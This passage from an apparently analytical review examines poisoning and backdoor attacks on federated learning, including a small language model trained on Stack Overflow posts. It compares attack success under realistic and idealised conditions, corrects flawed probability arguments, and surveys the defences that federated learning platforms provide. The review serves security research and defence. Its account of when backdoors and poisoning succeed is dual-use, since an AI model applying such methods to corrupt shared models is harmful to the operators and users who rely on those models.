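Khan and colleagues simulated a much larger population, using posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They trained a small language model for 1,500 rounds. In each round, the server drew 50 users and took the plain mean of their updates. An untargeted attack did serious damage when 20% of users were malicious, which would mean hacking more than 60,000 devices. The paper is inconsistent about when the attack had no effect, giving the threshold as below 5% in one sentence and below 2% in another.

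A large population can't fully explain why the plain mean withstood the attack. If 1% of users are malicious, about 39% of rounds include at least one, and a single malicious client can set the mean to any value. The attack must have been too weak to exploit this. It was designed to evade robust rules, so it makes limited changes, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues let the attacker multiply its update almost without limit. The server also used Adam, a training method that takes smaller steps after unusually large updates, which may have weakened the attack further.

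In another large simulation, Mouri and colleagues trained on the Purchase data with 10,000 clients, using 100 in each round. The server used SignGuard, a defence that filters updates by the signs of their values. Even with this defence, accuracy fell by 22 points when 5% of clients were malicious and by 73 points when 20% were. The test had fewer clients than the Stack Overflow one, but its server was defended. The strength of the attack and the share of malicious clients probably matter more than the total number of clients.

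### Backdoors with random participation

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors under conditions they consider realistic. In their software, TFLlib, the server chooses clients at random, and between 1% and 10% of clients are malicious. Attackers can't see honest clients' updates or scale up their own. Clients have non-IID data, some have slow devices, and some lose their connection before sending an update. The server uses federated averaging with no defence.

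They ran up to six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data, and compared the results with those under ideal conditions, where clients had IID data (except on FEMNIST), equal devices and reliable connections. They averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of training, instead of reporting the final round's rate, and measured how much it varied.

Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Under realistic ones, the results depended strongly on the attack and the data:

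- On hospital records from Texas, a backdoor on rare inputs remained effective, while the other three attacks tested did much worse.
- On Purchase, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients succeeded often at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same time, so an operator would probably have noticed.
- On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several attacks still succeeded most of the time.

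Adding malicious clients didn't always strengthen a backdoor, and some attacks with high average success varied widely from round to round. Results from the final round alone could easily make such an attack look much more or less effective than it was.

The study supports the claim that ideal conditions exaggerate how well backdoors work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of random participation. According to the appendix, all the tests used random selection, so the weaker results may come mainly from the clients' data and devices. The ban on scaling could also explain why one attack, which relies on scaling up its update, did badly. The simulation had only 100 clients, with 10 in each round, so it looks more like a large consortium than a phone app.

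Chen and colleagues also use two calculations to argue that earlier studies assumed too much. In the first, they suppose that an attacker wants a 99% chance of having at least four malicious clients among the ten in a round, and conclude that at least 71 of the 100 clients must be malicious. This is correct if the server can draw the same client twice in a round. If it draws ten different clients, as servers normally do, 69 are enough, giving a probability of 99.1%. The difference is small, but the requirement of four is arbitrary, and in their own tests backdoors succeeded with at most ten malicious clients in total.

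Their second calculation is more misleading. They say that if each client has a 10% chance of selection, an attack lasting five rounds has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But that is the probability that the server picks one particular client five times in a row. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients needs the server to pick at least one of them each round. The chance of that is about 67% per round and 13% for five rounds in a row, so it would happen many times over 2,000 rounds.

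### What the platforms offer

Chen and colleagues also list 14 software platforms for federated learning and the defences each one provides. Only IBM FL, Alibaba's FederatedScope and Flower have a robust aggregation rule. The other 11, which include platforms from Google, Microsoft, Huawei and ByteDance, have none. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that industry has ignored most of the research.

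The documentation of three of the platforms lists more than their table does.

| Platform | Defences listed by Chen and colleagues | Defences in the platform's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | Krum, Bulyan | Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, median, trimmed mean |
| FedML | None | Norm clipping, Krum, median, geometric median, trimmed mean, FoolsGold, RLR, CRFL and others |
| TensorFlow Federated (Google) | None | Removal of extreme updates, norm clipping |

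At least five of the 14 platforms therefore offer some defence. FedML has the widest choice, although *FedMLSecurity*, the paper that introduced its defences, presents them as a benchmark for simulating attacks rather than as protection for a live system. Flower's *strategy* documentation also includes four versions of clipping for differential privacy, two that run on the clients and two on the server. NVIDIA lists defence against model poisoning and backdoors among the security goals of its FLARE platform, which is not one of the 14.

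Google's defaults are the most informative, because they show what its engineers recommend for ordinary use. TensorFlow's *Tuning recommended aggregations for learning* describes two steps before averaging:

1. If an update contains an extremely large value, replace the whole update with zeros. The threshold is twice the estimated 98th percentile of clients' largest values, plus one. If that percentile is 5, an update with any value above 11 counts as zero.
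2. Shorten any update that is longer than the estimated 80th percentile of update lengths.

The server adjusts both limits as training proceeds, so developers don't have to choose a fixed clipping limit in advance. The first step would catch an update multiplied by 10²⁰, and the second would limit a subtler one. TensorFlow's *tff.learning.secure_aggregator* combines the same two steps with secure aggregation, a feature that Chen and colleagues also omit from their entry for this platform.

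These defaults closely resemble the lightweight defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend, but the documentation describes them as protection against corrupted data and outliers, not attackers. The steps run on the clients before the server adds up the updates, so a hacked phone could skip them unless the operator also required proof that each update's length is within the limit, as in RoFL or ACORN.

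None of these lists includes FLTrust, DnC or FLAME, which performed best against untargeted attacks in FLPoison, although FedML's list is only a selection. Most of the defences the platforms offer are older aggregation rules or preprocessing methods.

### What operators have described

A platform may include features that its users don't switch on. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that real applications used only the plain mean, citing Gboard, Siri, IBM's platform and a credit-risk system at the Chinese bank WeBank. Their claim covers only how servers combined the updates, which may have been clipped first. An operator that trains with differential privacy has to limit each client's influence, usually by clipping, which also gives some protection from poisoning.

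In Google's newest Gboard system, secure hardware does the training and could enforce a cap on each phone's data, which would make the cap harder to evade.

Apple researchers have proposed a more complete design. Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis*, combine several checks that don't reveal any individual update:

- Each contribution carries an anonymous token showing that it comes from a genuine device.
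- A limit on tokens stops one device from contributing many times.
- Each device splits its update between two servers and proves that the update is valid, for example that its length is at most 1.
- The servers can reject a whole batch if contributions arrive at more than twice the expected rate, which may be a sign of fake clients.

The proofs limit malicious updates as norm clipping does, but a hacked phone can't skip them. The tokens also address the main gap in the argument about cost, because they require an attacker to use real devices instead of just creating accounts.

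The limit holds only if both servers follow the protocol, since either one could corrupt the result. Like other length checks, it doesn't rule out backdoors. Talwar and colleagues present the architecture as a proposal, so it is evidence of what Apple's researchers consider practical, not of what runs on iPhones.

### Attacks that leave no record

None of these studies reports a confirmed poisoning attack on a production system, but this offers little reassurance because operators often couldn't expect to notice one. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, because it has no unpoisoned model for comparison. A backdoor would be even harder to notice than this loss of accuracy.

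Secure aggregation also hides the individual updates that an investigator would need. Talwar and colleagues went further and designed their system to keep few logs, so that nobody can tell which devices took part. This protects honest users, but an operator who discovered a backdoor might be unable to trace its source.

The case for relying on defences that need little computation depends on the share of malicious clients being small, but nobody has measured that share for Gboard, Siri or any other large system. Simulations can't supply it, because the experimenter chooses the share, such as 0.01%, and then measures its effect. Production data are also private, so Shejwalkar and colleagues used public datasets and created their 34,000 FEMNIST clients by dividing each of 3,400 people's handwriting into ten parts.
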